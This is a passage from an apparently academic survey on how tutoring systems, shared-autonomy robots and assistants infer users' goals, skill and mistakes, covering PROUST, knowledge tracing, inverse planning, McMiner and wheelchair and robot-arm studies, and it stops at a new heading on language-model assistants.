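PROUST's main test was a harder exercise, the Rainfall Problem, in which Noah needs to know when to launch his ark. The program must read each day's rainfall until Noah types 99999, reject negative values, and print the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, the average and the maximum. PROUST analyses a solution as follows:

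1. It divides the task into goals. There is often more than one way to do this, and each is called a goal decomposition. One student might count valid days and rainy days directly, while another counts dry days and rainy days and adds the two.
2. For each goal, it looks up plans, which are standard ways of achieving that goal in code. The plan for a counter sets a variable to 0 before the loop and adds 1 to it inside the loop.
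3. It compares each plan with the student's code. If they differ, it looks for a rule that explains the difference as a harmless variation or a known mistake.
4. It uses the interpretation so far to predict the rest of the program. If Count holds the number of valid days, for example, the calculation of the average should divide by Count.
5. If an interpretation involves a bug, it looks for another one with fewer or less serious bugs.

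PROUST's library of plans came partly from beginners' programs and included many plans that an expert would never think of using. With only good plans, PROUST would have had no explanation for much of what beginners write.

One program shows how PROUST chose between two readings. The student added 1 to a variable called Valid on dry days and 1 to Rainy on rainy days, then divided the total rainfall by Valid. On the first reading, the student meant Valid to count every valid day, wrote the update separately for dry and rainy days, and left out one of the two copies by a slip, perhaps while editing. On the second, the student meant to count dry and rainy days separately and forgot to add the two counts. Valid would then mean dry days in one place and all valid days in another, which Johnson and Soloway consider a sign of serious trouble with designing programs. PROUST preferred the first reading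 because it ranked that bug as less severe.

When two readings fit the code about equally well, this ranking leads PROUST to choose the one that assumes the student is more competent. If that assumption is wrong, the student learns where to put a missing line but not why a variable should have only one meaning.

### PROUST's results

Johnson and Soloway ran PROUST on 206 students' solutions to the Rainfall Problem. They used each student's first version without syntax errors, so the programs still had many other bugs.

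| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Student programs | 206 |
| Programs with a complete bug report | 137 (67%) |
| Bugs in those 137 programs | 444 |
| Bugs recognised correctly | 419 (94%) |
| Bugs missed | 25 (6%) |
| False alarms | 32 |

The 94% applies only to programs that PROUST could interpret with some confidence. It gave no complete report on the other 69, because its designers thought bad advice was worse than none. Even in the programs it could interpret, about one in 14 of the bugs it reported was a false alarm.

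The designers thought they could raise the overall success rate to 80%, but they expected three kinds of program to remain a problem: those with bugs too rare to be worth adding to the library, those using plans that nobody had foreseen, and those with ambiguities that only a conversation with the student could resolve. They recommended sending the students who wrote these programs to a human teacher.

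An earlier system, MENO, compared students' programs with a list of bug templates without considering the context. Johnson and Soloway write that it "failed miserably", because the same line can be right in one program and wrong in another. A template that flagged "New := New+1" would also flag every working counter, and one that allowed counters would miss the averaging mistake. In *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* (1984), Johnson and Soloway argue that starting from a program's faulty behaviour doesn't work much better, because beginners design their programs in so many ways and usually make several mistakes at once. An infinite loop, for example, can have many causes.

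The number of bugs in a program depends on what the student was trying to do. *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business* (Johnson, Draper and Soloway, 1983) discusses a rainfall program in which an inner WHILE loop keeps reading a new value as long as the last one was negative. If the user types a negative number and then 99999, the program treats 99999 as rainfall. If the student wanted a loop that filters out bad values, the program has one bug, a missing check for 99999 after the loop. If the student wanted an IF statement that skips bad values, it has three: WHILE in place of IF, an unnecessary READ, and a missing ELSE. The first interpretation is more plausible because it requires fewer bugs. But in another version of the program, each interpretation requires two bugs, and the rest of the code doesn't show which is right.

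The choice also depends on the programmer's skill. The researchers had seen beginners confuse IF and WHILE, but they wouldn't expect a professional to do so. So a professional's WHILE is stronger evidence that the programmer wanted a loop, just as an expert's click on "Delete row" is stronger evidence that the user wanted the row deleted.

Narrowing the task makes diagnosis easier. In *Developing and Evaluating a Machine-Scorable, Constrained Constructed-Response Item*, Braun, Bennett and colleagues (1989) asked high-school students to correct a faulty program instead of writing one. PROUST could analyse 94% of 734 solutions to the Rainfall Problem, compared with 79% in an earlier study where students wrote the whole program. MicroPROUST, a version one tenth the size, went from 42% to 83% on a different problem. The researchers hadn't changed either system's knowledge for the new task, though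 some of PROUST's gain may have come from testing a different group of students.

MicroPROUST and a human reader agreed in 94% of 186 cases on whether a solution was free of bugs, but on individual bugs they agreed 384 times and disagreed 322 times. Human readers often disagree about bugs too, so not all of these disagreements were the software's mistakes. More worryingly, 114 of the 123 solutions that MicroPROUST couldn't analyse were wrong, so most of the students who got no diagnosis needed one.

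### Slips and guesses

PROUST examines one program at a time. A tutor that follows a student through a course can also keep a running estimate of what the student knows and use it to interpret the next mistake.

The ACT Programming Tutor, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains several hundred rules for writing correct code. It compares each step a student takes with those rules. If no rule matches, it reports an error and lets the student try again. It also updates the probability that the student has learned the rule that the step required, a method called knowledge tracing. In the version that Corbett and Anderson (1992) evaluate in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, each rule has four parameters:

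- the probability that the student knows the rule before using it for the first time, perhaps from reading the textbook
- the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it at each opportunity to use it
- slip, *s*, the probability of making an error despite knowing the rule
- guess, *g*, the probability of getting the step right without knowing the rule

A slip in this sense is any error by someone who knows the rule, so it includes more than a wrong keystroke. If *p* is the probability that the student knows the rule, then after a wrong answer

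P(knows | wrong) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

Suppose the probability of a slip is 0.1 and that of a lucky guess is 0.2. If a student who was 90% likely to know the rule gives a wrong answer, the probability that they know it falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08) = 0.53. For a student who was 30% likely to know it, the probability falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56) = 0.05. The wrong answer is equally strong evidence in both cases, because it is eight times as likely from someone who doesn't know the rule. But the first student may well have slipped, while the second almost certainly doesn't know the rule. A second wrong answer would lower the first student's probability to 0.12, ignoring any learning in between.

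The tutor sets extra exercises until the probability reaches 0.95 for every rule in a section. Students still differed afterwards, although this should have brought them all to much the same level. Among 25 students on a Lisp programming course, those who had needed more exercises to reach 0.95 did worse on the test that followed, with a correlation of −0.44.

One likely reason is that the parameters varied from rule to rule but were the same for every student. Corbett, Anderson and colleagues explain in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (1994) that a tutor fitted to the average student underestimates what fast learners know and gives them unnecessary practice. It also overestimates what slow learners know and lets them stop too soon.

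They tried to correct this by giving each student four weights, one for each kind of parameter, based on how many errors the student had made so far. In a study with 20 students, the predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with scores on a test given after everyone had supposedly mastered the material. This is weak evidence of an improvement in such a small group (p < 0.10). The students' raw error rates while using the tutor predicted their scores much better, with a correlation of −0.63.

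The model also overestimated the students' performance on that test, predicting that they would complete 87% of the exercises correctly when they completed 76%. The researchers found little sign that forgetting or poor motivation was to blame. They think the students had probably learned rules that worked in the tutor but were not quite right. In Corbett and Anderson's example, students at the start of the course can manage simple Lisp lists by thinking of them as everyday lists, and may not understand how lists are structured until they meet lists inside other lists. Students can therefore give a series of correct answers while holding a false belief, and no adjustment to slip or guess would reveal it.

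### Wrong rules in algebra

Knowledge tracing estimates whether a student has learned the right rule, but it does not identify the rule the student used instead. A wrong procedure that a student applies consistently is called a mal-rule. Mal-rules are useful for diagnosis because each one predicts a particular wrong answer.

| Skill | Mal-rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a term across the equation | Keep its sign | x + 3 = 8 becomes x = 8 + 3 |
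| Dividing by a coefficient | Multiply instead | 3x = 12 becomes x = 36 |
| Multiplying out brackets | Multiply only the first term | 3(2 + 5x) becomes 6 + 5x |
| Combining terms | Add unlike terms | 1 + 3x becomes 4x |

A student who solves x + 3 = 8 and gets 11 has probably moved the 3 to the other side without changing its sign. One who gets 6 has more likely made a mistake in subtraction.

Software can infer mal-rules by inverse planning, treating the student's goal as known and their understanding as unknown. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, developed a general method for inferring what people believe about the effects of their actions. In a simple environment, it was about as accurate as human observers. Reddy and colleagues addressed much the same problem when they inferred Lunar Lander players' beliefs about the controls.

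Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2016), in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, applied the approach to algebra. Students typed their solutions line by line, without having to correct one step before taking the next. The model gives the probability of each step as

P(step | equation) ∝ exp(β × Q_h(equation, step))

where *h* is the student's understanding of algebra and Q_h measures how well the step seems to lead to a solution, given that understanding. Someone who keeps the sign when moving a term expects a different equation to result, so the same move has a different value for them.

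The model represents a student's understanding as six numbers. Four describe the skills in the table, such as the probability that the student changes the sign correctly when moving a term. The fifth is the probability of doing arithmetic correctly, and the sixth is β, which the model estimates separately for each student. Here a low β means the student takes steps that don't help solve the equation, or gives up.

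The calculation starts from a prior that favours proficiency, so it treats students as competent until their work suggests otherwise. That is reasonable for people who have studied algebra. But if a student has seen only a few equations with brackets, the estimate of their skill with brackets will depend heavily on the prior, and a weak student may appear more capable than they are. The output is a probability distribution for each skill, so it at least shows which estimates are based on little evidence.

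β is harder to interpret. A low value may come from a student who often gives up, but it may also mean that the model describes the student badly. Alanqary and colleagues' fitted rate of random actions had the same weakness, since it rose when they left a real kind of mistake out of their model. Rafferty and colleagues did not use β to choose feedback.

### Does a diagnosis help the student?

To test whether these estimates were useful, Rafferty and colleagues recruited 200 people online who had taken an algebra course but no college mathematics beyond algebra. They analysed data from the 164 who completed all three sessions. In the first session, participants solved 24 equations and answered 12 multiple-choice questions. In the second, they watched a short video about one skill and did practice problems. The skill was either the participant's weakest according to the model (targeted feedback)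 or one chosen at random from five (random feedback). The third session repeated the first session's test with different numbers.

Participants improved from an average of 12.4 correct equations to 16.6, but those given targeted feedback did not improve reliably more than those given random feedback.

The participants' skill profiles suggest why. The researchers counted a skill as mastered if its estimated proficiency was at least 0.85. 35% of participants had mastered all five skills, so there was no serious weakness to target. Another 14% had mastered none, so any feedback would have covered something they needed. Targeting could make a clear difference only for the remaining 51%. In that group, people who received targeted feedback gained 5.3 correct equations, compared with 3.0 for those who received random feedback (p < 0.05).

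Among all participants, those who received feedback on an unmastered skill improved more than those whose feedback covered a mastered one (p < 0.01). This is weaker evidence that the diagnosis was useful, because people were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and those with an unmastered skill may have had more room to improve. The comparison within the 51% is fairer because the kind of feedback those people received was random. However, the researchers singled out that group only after seeing the overall result, and the advantage shrank to 4.2 against 2.7 (p = 0.07) when they raised the standard for mastery to 0.9.

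The model's diagnoses seem reasonable. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths report in *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (2020) that they were consistent with those of experienced teachers. According to the same article, the main obstacle to using inverse planning in a new subject is describing the misunderstandings students might have. For fraction arithmetic, the researchers could borrow an existing model. Rafferty and colleagues note in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning* that earlier research had found that a limited number of mal-rules explain many mistakes with fractions, and that these include both carrying out a method incorrectly and choosing the wrong method.

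A tutor can also choose tasks that distinguish one misunderstanding from another. The equation 3x = 12 can show whether a student multiplies by the coefficient when they should divide, because multiplying gives 36 and dividing gives 4. With −x = 4, both give −4. *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, Rafferty's dissertation, presents a method for predicting how much a game will reveal about what its players know. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs provided up to twice as much information as a design chosen without the method.

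### Finding misconceptions with language models

Language models offer a way to diagnose mistakes without listing every possible misunderstanding in advance. Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) tested this in *McMining* with McMiner, which gives a language model several programming problems and one student's solutions and asks what false belief the code might reveal.

In one tutoring example, a student has to write a Python program that computes the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The student's program multiplies together the numbers produced by range(n). Because range(n) starts at 0, the result is 0 for any positive n. The student may believe that range(n) runs from 1 to n, or may know how it works and have forgotten to add 1 to each number. If the student made the same mistake in other programs, the false belief would become more likely.

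The test had 1,675 code samples, of which 1,063 showed one of 67 misconceptions. Al-Hossami and Bunescu grouped the samples into 339 sets of four to eight, as if each set came from one student. McMiner reached 82.0% accuracy when Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, examined each set as a whole. The best result from examining programs separately and choosing the most frequent diagnosis was 78.5%. Examining the whole set helped in only three of the six model configurations, so the benefit of combining evidence also depends on the model.

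McMiner was right about 93.3% of the sets that contained a misconception but only 59.3% of those that contained none. These false alarms matter more when misconceptions are rare. If 20 students in a class of 100 had a misconception and these rates held, McMiner would correctly diagnose about 19 of them and wrongly attribute a misconception to about 33 of the 80 who had none.

Of the 67 misconceptions, 64 are common, documented ones, and the researchers made up the other three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserted them into correct programs, so the test code did not come from students who held them. A language model, given a separate prompt to check the altered programs, found the intended mistake in about 90% of them. The most accurate version of McMiner also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have made the mistakes easier to find. Each set of programs had only one main misconception, whereas a real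 student may have several that interact.

McMiner found 41 misconceptions that were not on the original list, such as the belief that Python's two division operators are interchangeable. A language model can therefore propose explanations that a designer hadn't thought of, but code that is consistent with a belief doesn't show that anyone holds it. Accuracy was over 95% for simple confusions, such as writing = for ==, but only 42% to 50% for misconceptions that require reasoning from the student's point of view, such as mistakes about the order of operations. Newer models may do better. Al-Hossami and Bunescu leave a systematic test on real students' work to future research.

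### When users set their own goals

All these systems depend on the assignment. Without it, the averaging program could pass for a correct program that adds up every whole number from the user's input to 99,998 and reports the average. That would be a strange goal, but apart from the variable name New, little in the code suggests that the student had a different one. PROUST could identify "New := New+1" as a mistake only because the teacher had asked for something different.

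Knowledge tracing has the same difficulty because it requires each step to be marked right or wrong. Suppose a spreadsheet user either knows the two row commands or has them mixed up, with the same slip and guess rates as before, and there is a 20% chance that they want to delete the row. A click on "Delete row" is then only 2.6 times as likely from a user who has the commands mixed up as from one who knows them, whereas a definite error is eight times as likely. If the user was 90% likely to know the commands, the click lowers that probability to 77%, while a definite error would lower it to 53%.

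When PROUST or the algebra model favours explanations that assume a competent student, it may classify a serious misunderstanding as a minor one, but it can still detect that something went wrong. An assistant that assumes its user is competent may conclude that they meant to do exactly what they did, and so miss the mistake.

Tutors also see many attempts at the same task. PROUST's knowledge of the Rainfall Problem came from about 150 programs written to solve it. Nobody could study 150 attempts at every report, budget or mailing list that people make with a spreadsheet. An assistant also can't set its users a more revealing task, as a tutor can, when their work is ambiguous.

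But people use the same commands for many purposes. Someone who thinks "Delete row" only empties the cells will make the same mistake in a budget and a guest list. A designer could therefore collect mal-rules for the tool instead of for each task, using tutorial exercises and cases where users undo a command and try another. An assistant could use this catalogue to identify which misunderstandings to consider, but it would still have to weigh them against the possibility that the user wants the row gone.

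## Deciding whether to act, correct, ask or leave alone

Even with a good estimate of a user's skill, an assistant will often be unsure what the user wants, and it still has to choose a response. When a user clicks "Delete row", the spreadsheet assistant can leave the command alone, correct it by clearing the cells instead, or ask what the user wants. The best choice depends on how likely each goal is and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

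### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the likeliest goal has probability *p*, a wrong act costs *L* and a question costs *c*, because it interrupts the user. Acting on the likeliest goal has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If acting on the wrong goal carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure of the user's goal. An assistant that assumes the user's skill is β = 2 is 93% sure that the user wanted the row deleted, so it lets the deletion go ahead, with an expected loss of 0.68. If the user is really a novice with β = 0.25, they probably wanted the cells cleared, and the expected loss from the deletion is 7.1. An assistant that doesn't know the user's skill finds the two goals about equally likely. Acting on either one has an expected loss of about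 5, so it asks.

Overestimating a user's skill leads the assistant to infer the wrong goal and keeps it from asking the question that would reveal the error. It also misses the evidence about the user's skill that the answer would have provided.

The table applies the same rule to clicks on both commands. It gives the total loss from wrong actions and questions for 1,000 users, of whom 200 want to delete a row and 800 want to clear one.

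| β the assistant assumes | What it does | Cost with novices (β = 0.25) | Cost with experienced users (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Follows every click | 3,780 | 180 |
| 2 or 0.25, equally likely | Asks after "Delete row", follows "Clear contents" | 1,180 | 250 |
| 0.25 | Asks after every click | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the assistant can only guess, overrating novices and underrating experienced users do about equal harm. When it can also ask, overrating novices raises the cost by 2,780 compared with assuming the correct β, while underrating experienced users raises it by only 820. Treating β as unknown is a good compromise, with a cost 180 higher than under the correct β for novices and about 70 higher for experienced users.

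These results depend on the penalties. If users would notice and undo a wrong action, making its penalty only 2, asking would never be better than acting on the more likely of two goals. Users might notice and undo the action if they had made a slip, but probably not if they held a false belief.

The calculation also assumes that the user answers correctly. Someone who thinks "Delete row" empties the cells will say yes if the assistant asks "Do you want to delete this row?" A better question is about the outcome, such as whether the rows below should move up.

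### Intended and measured commands

Researchers have tested several of these choices on assistive robots, where an unwanted correction can physically push against the user. Some people with severe motor impairments steer a wheelchair with hard and soft sips and puffs through a straw. They often make execution errors with this sip-and-puff interface because breath is hard to regulate, especially when they are tired or stressed or there is saliva in the straw.

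Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, separate the command a user intended from the command the sensor measured. They use three probability distributions, which software can fit to each user:

- **The control policy** gives the probability that the user wants each action, such as moving forward, given their goals and beliefs.
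- **The internal model** gives the probability that the user will try each kind of breath to produce that action.
- **The distortion model** gives the probability that the sensor will register each kind of breath, given the one the user intended.

The software combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action)

The sum runs over the breaths the user might have intended, and P(action) comes from the control policy. The internal model allows for false beliefs about the controls, and the distortion model for execution errors.

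Suppose a hard puff switches the robot to another mode and a soft puff moves it. Based on the route, there is a 90% chance that the user wants to switch and a 10% chance that they want to move, but the sensor registers a soft puff. This user knows the controls, but 30% of their hard puffs come out soft, while 90% of their soft puffs register correctly. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for switching and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for moving, so the chance that the user wanted to switch is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09) = 75%. If only 2% of their hard puffs came out soft, the chance would be 17%, and the software should leave the command alone.

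The researchers fitted both models using tasks with known goals. They fitted the internal model by showing people an action and asking which breath would produce it, and the distortion model by naming a breath and asking people to produce it.

The software intervenes only if the likeliest action calls for a different breath from the measured one and the entropy of its estimate is below a threshold. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty:

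H = −Σ *p* log *p*

It is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely.

### Blocking a mistake or replacing it

When the software intervenes, it can block the command, which Gopinath and colleagues call filtering, or replace it with the one it infers the user intended, which they call correcting. They compared both methods against no assistance in a study of ten people, who used a sip-and-puff interface to guide a simulated robot along set paths. The robot could move in only one direction or rotate at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. Each person did 12 trials of up to 50 seconds with each kind of assistance.

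Correcting worked best. People finished sooner, succeeded more often and reported a lower workload. Filtering was slower than no assistance. In successful trials, both kinds of assistance kept mode switches to the minimum of five, whereas unassisted people made up to three times as many.

Filtering was slow partly because it blocked a method that worked. Two anticlockwise mode switches have the same effect as one clockwise switch, so an unassisted person who forgot the shorter way could reach the same mode with two quick breaths. The filter blocked the first breath every time, and the person had to stop and work out which input it would accept.

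The study shows that correction can help when the software has good information about the user's next step. But the paths were set in advance and the software enforced the best sequence of mode switches, so the study couldn't show how often correction would override a user with a different plan. In simulations, both kinds of assistance helped less as users' knowledge of the controls got worse. Correction was therefore more useful for unsteady breathing than for confusion about what each breath does.

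### Helping before the goal is clear

A system can sometimes help before it is confident of the user's goal. In shared autonomy, a person controls a machine jointly with software that infers the person's goal. Many such systems predict a single goal and then help the user reach it, so they do little while several goals remain plausible. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that instead looks for movements that would help with several goals at once.

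At each moment, their software chooses the robot action *a* that minimises

Σ P(goal) × Q(goal, *x*, *u*, *a*)

where *x* is the present situation, *u* is the user's command, and Q is the expected cost of finishing the task if that goal is the right one. If three pieces of food lie on a plate, for example, the robot can turn the fork downwards and move towards the plate before it knows which piece the user wants.

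The exact calculation would have to account for how each movement might affect what the robot later learns about the goal. Hindsight optimization avoids this by assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the software assigns no value to gathering information and never asks a question. Javdani and colleagues argue that this is reasonable with a joystick because the user provides evidence by continuing to steer. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people are frustrated when a system keeps consulting them.

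A spreadsheet click is different, because the user may move on to other work without giving further evidence about the row. But the assistant can still take an action that helps whichever of the two goals the user has, such as deleting the row while keeping a copy the user can restore.

The software infers the goal only from the user's commands, not from the arm's movements. If it used the movements, its confidence in a goal would rise simply because it had been steering the arm towards that goal. An assistant that edits documents could make the same mistake by treating its own earlier edits as evidence of what the user wants.

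Javdani and colleagues first tested the method with ten people who had experience in robotics. Each used a robot arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With the new method, they finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021) than with blending, a conventional method that combines the user's command with help towards the most likely goal. But they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, though the difference in preference was not statistically significant. One said they disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". Those who preferred blending had often been steering against the robot's help.

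In the second, harder test, people had to use a two-way joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three pieces of food. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. They compared the two methods with direct control and with a fully autonomous robot that chose the food.

In this task, the blending system could not confidently predict the goal 69% of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to make its first confident prediction. By then users had already turned the fork, the hardest part of the task. Blending was not reliably faster or more successful than direct control. Hindsight optimization was both, and eight of the 22 people never needed to switch modes when using it. People also liked it more than blending (p = 0.012), even though they felt less in control. They seem to have cared more about when the help came than about how much control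 they kept.

However, the method had a serious flaw. When the camera gave the wrong position for the food, users tried to adjust the fork, but the robot kept pushing it back to the wrong place. The software's list of possible goals did not include the right position, so the robot overrode users who knew better where the food was.

### Letting confidence set the amount of help

An assistant can also gradually take more control as the user's goal becomes clearer. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) use entropy to decide how much control to take in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. They divide the entropy by its largest possible value to get a number Ĥ between 0 and 1. Their controller gives weight Ĥ to following the user's command and weight 1 − Ĥ to approaching the possible goals, with each goal weighted in proportion to its probability.

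Twenty people used a game controller to make a robot pick three items out of a container, while software inferred the target from the robot's movements and the person's gaze. They took 4.40 seconds per item on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds for two methods based on the distance to objects. The software reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.60 seconds on average. The study did not compare people of different skill levels or show how much of the gain came from gaze.

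Entropy measures how uncertain the model is rather than how likely it is to be wrong, so it can be too low when the software overrates the user. After the same click on "Delete row", Ĥ would be 0.36 for an assistant that assumed β = 2, 0.87 for one that assumed β = 0.25, and almost 1 for one that didn't know the user's skill. The first assistant would give 64% of the weight to its own inference, and the last would give almost none. An entropy threshold can therefore protect a novice only if the model allows for the possibility that the user is a novice.

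Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train a system called BRACE to choose how much to help, based on the probability of each possible goal and on nearby obstacles. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the best amount of help falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings become more restrictive. This seems to conflict with Javdani and colleagues' advice to help early, but the proof assumes that help is worth more for the user's real goal than for the average goal. That assumption fails when the same movement serves every goal, as turning the fork does, so uncertainty about the goal is then no reason to help less.

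In a study of 12 people moving a cursor past obstacles, BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, compared with 72.1% without help and 86.8% when they set the amount of help themselves.

BRACE started from a model of the user with a single β of 10, fitted to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. The researchers report gains for every quarter of the participants by skill, including 12.3% for the weakest. This is encouraging because the model doesn't adjust β to the individual, but with 12 participants, each quarter is only three people. If the 12.3% refers to the success rate, the weakest gained much less than the average participant, whose success rate rose by 36%. This could be because β was too high for them, or because people with erratic movements are harder to help.

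The possible goals in these studies came from a fixed list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose new goals as the task goes on, such as putting food in an oven once the user has opened it. Their software compares the user's joystick commands with the movements each goal would require, and it has several safeguards against overconfidence:

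- It helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8.
- Even then, it contributes only a tenth of the combined command, so the user can easily override it.
- It never gives a goal a probability above 0.95.
- If the user is steering away from every proposed goal, it stops helping.

The last safeguard addresses the problem that Javdani and colleagues had with the misplaced food. If no goal fits the user's behaviour, the software infers that its list of goals may be incomplete, not that the user is making a mistake. It could still misread a beginner who steers the wrong way, but the beginner would only go without help for a while.

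In a study of 12 people, participants succeeded about as often and about as quickly with this system as with direct control, but spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven preferred this system to the alternatives, and the twelfth preferred direct control.

### Adjusting help to the operator's skill

None of these robot systems estimates a person's general competence during a task. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) comes closer by estimating how well the person anticipates the robot. It uses a level-k model, which describes people by how many steps they reason ahead about a partner. At the lowest level, a person acts as though the robot weren't there. The robot's first policy is the best response to that person, the next human level is the best response to that policy, and so on.

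While the person and the robot work together, the software compares the machine's actual movement with the movement it predicts for each of five human levels. It gives higher probability to levels with smaller prediction errors. Then it chooses the robot action with the best expected result across all five levels, instead of assuming that the most likely level is correct.

In one simulated task, the new method reduced the total cost by 40.1% compared with responding only to the most likely skill level, and by 27.5% compared with averaging the robot's stored responses to each level. This supports keeping the uncertainty about a person's skill in the calculation, as the spreadsheet assistant does when it considers both values of β. But the new method required the most effort from the simulated person, which could matter to someone using a robot because of a disability.

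The researchers tested the method only on a simulated person, whose actions they generated from the same five levels that the software used. They also assumed that the person's goal was known, so their system estimates just one aspect of competence. Javdani and colleagues' system instead estimates the goal, using a fixed model of how people steer. Neither system has to determine whether an odd movement shows an unusual goal or a lack of skill.

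*SAPS* offers some evidence on how the benefits of assistance vary with experience. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a robot that can attempt a task on its own from camera images and a written instruction. A person watches and intervenes when it goes wrong. The software makes no attempt to infer intent from the person's commands. It combines them with the robot's planned movement in one of three ways:

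- **Takeover** gives the person full control whenever they touch the controls.
- **Blending** gives the person and the robot equal weight.
- **Cosine** gives the robot almost all the weight if the two commands point the same way, half if they are at right angles, and almost none if they are opposed.

With an experienced operator, the three methods succeeded in 92.6% to 97.4% of trials on ten simulated tasks. The operator succeeded in 98.8% of trials with direct control, so the assistance did not raise the success rate. It did make successful trials faster, at 11 to 13 seconds on average instead of 46, and the operator had to give commands for only 10.8% to 30.0% of the steps.

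The researchers also tested 14 people with varying experience, 13 of whom used the real robot as well. The table gives their success rates.

| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Direct control | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine | 75.0% | 67.2% |

Success rates generally rose much more for these people than for the experienced operator, who had little room to improve. Zhou and colleagues suggest that less experienced users may benefit more from shared autonomy. That is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks, so the gap between their success rates doesn't measure skill alone. The 14 people also weren't all beginners, since their median rating of their own experience with robots was 4 out of 7.

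Blending did not improve success in the simulation, probably because one task required people to keep pushing in the opposite direction from the robot. Blending weighted the two commands equally, so they largely cancelled out. Takeover and Cosine let a persistent user override the robot, which is a simple way to allow for the software being wrong. This works less well when a beginner persists in a mistake.

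### What users lose when software corrects them

A common objection to correction is that it takes control away from the user, even when it improves the result, and there is good evidence for this. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people pick up objects with a robot arm and varied the robot's share of control. When the robot had more control, performance improved but people felt less in charge. The software already knew which object to approach, so better inference of the user's goal would not alone have prevented this.

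Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared direct control of a robot arm with full autonomy. Autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with direct control. In another study they review, people who could adjust the assistance chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

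Skill may affect how much people mind being assisted. Zhou and colleagues tested their system with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms. On the real robot, he was 15.5% faster with assistance and just as successful. But he preferred direct control, which none of the 13 less specialised users of the real robot ranked first. He rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three kinds of assistance. He was only one person, and he had no training with the assistance, so his preference might have changed with practice.

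Correction does not always make people feel less in control. In Genua and colleagues' study, people rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the entropy method and 5.80 with a method that left them in charge until the arm was near the target. The difference was not significant, although the average level of autonomy was 0.68 with the first method and 0.23 with the second. The slowest method scored 3.10, and participants often described its behaviour as abrupt. In Gopinath and colleagues' study, people strongly preferred having their commands corrected to having them blocked or left alone.

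Perhaps people mind most when the software follows a plan that isn't theirs. Correcting a misread puff gives the user the command they meant, while pulling an arm along a different route replaces their plan. This would explain why some users in Fu and colleagues' study complained that *SAPS* "often resisted their inputs" and that another system, CASPER, kept interrupting with the wrong goal. But researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and *SAPS* did much better with users in its own study, so the choice of tasks and settings clearly matters too.

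This is a reason for an assistant to correct slips more readily than plans, and to show what it has changed, since users may not know where a problem came from. In the feeding study, 19 people failed at least once under direct control, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the system, the joystick or their view of the plate. Someone who doesn't realise they made a mistake may see a helpful correction as interference.

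A second objection is that people who never see their mistakes won't learn to avoid them. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that filtering could help people learn because it blocks a wrong command and makes them find the right one, much as a programming tutor rejects a wrong step and lets the student try again. Correction hides the mistake, but it could let someone with a recent injury start using a wheelchair sooner. The researchers therefore recommend correction for urgent tasks, such as crossing a road, and filtering for practice.

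This is a sensible proposal, but the study didn't measure learning. That would have required testing people without assistance after they had practised with each method. When the software is mistaken, filtering might also teach the user to avoid a command that was right.

The software's corrections can also become outdated as the user improves. If a wheelchair user's hard puffs come out soft 30% of the time at first and only 2% of the time after a month of practice, a model fitted on the first day will keep replacing soft puffs that the user intended. In the earlier example, it would estimate a 75% chance that the user wanted to switch modes when the real chance was 17%. An assistant that corrects people therefore has to keep measuring their skill, and it can do that only if it records the commands they gave as well as the ones it carried out.

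## What language-model assistants do with less skilled users

The wheelchair software contains a number for how often a particular user's hard puffs come out soft. A chat assistant has no comparable number, because its developers never write down P(message | goal), and nobody can read β from inside the model. Its assumptions about the person typing come from its training text, the people who rated its answers and its developers' instructions. Researchers therefore have to observe the assistant with less skilled users to find out how it treats them.

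### Where the assumptions come from

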